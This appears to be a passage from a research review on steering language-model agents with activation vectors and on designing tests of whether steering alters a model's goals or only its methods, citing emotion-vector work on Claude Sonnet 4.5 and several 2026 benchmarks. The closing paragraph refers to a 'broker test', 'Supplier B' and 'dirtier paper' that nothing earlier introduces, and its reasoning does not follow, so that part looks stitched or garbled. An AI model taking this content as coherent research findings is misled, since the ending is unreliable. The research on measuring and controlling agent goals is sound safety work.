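Researchers have begun to steer agents that act over several steps. The closest evidence comes from Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for emotion concepts. This changed both which activities the model said it preferred and how it acted in agent tasks.

However, an emotion can change behaviour without changing the goal. A frightened climber and a calm one may both want to reach the hut before dark, but the frightened one may take a reckless shortcut. Steering with an emotion vector could similarly change which methods a model is willing to use, how soon it gives up, or how good each option seems, while its goals stay the same. To find out whether the goal had changed, researchers would have to make the steered behaviour pointless, for instance by telling the model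 partway through that its action could no longer achieve anything, and check whether it stopped.

*RealControlBench* (2026) includes such a change of circumstances. It covers 3,109 situations in which an agent should use a software tool, ask for missing information or hold back because no suitable tool exists. In the multi-step version, a tool that was missing at first later becomes available. A vector that only pushes a model towards holding back should keep it from using the new tool, whereas a model that still has the goal of completing the request should use it. But the vectors steer decisions about tools, and a model can make those decisions well whatever its goal. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) looks for vectors that keep each agent in a team to its own job, which is closer to steering a persona than a goal.

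*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a more suitable set of tests, which it runs on unsteered agents. It changes the layout of a grid in ways that keep the task equally hard, adds situations with more than one goal, and looks for information about the goal in the model's activations before and after the model reasons. Researchers could repeat these tests with a steering vector applied.

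There appears to be no published test of whether a steered language-model agent finds a substitute when its preferred option disappears, stops when its action no longer affects the outcome, or relaxes after reaching a target. Schulz and Scheuber have designed a devaluation experiment for agents that learn from rewards, but they haven't run it, and it doesn't involve steering. The broker test would be the best to run first. It requires adding one sentence to the catalogue, without criticizing Supplier B, and an assistant that wants lower emissions should respond by buying the dirtier paper.
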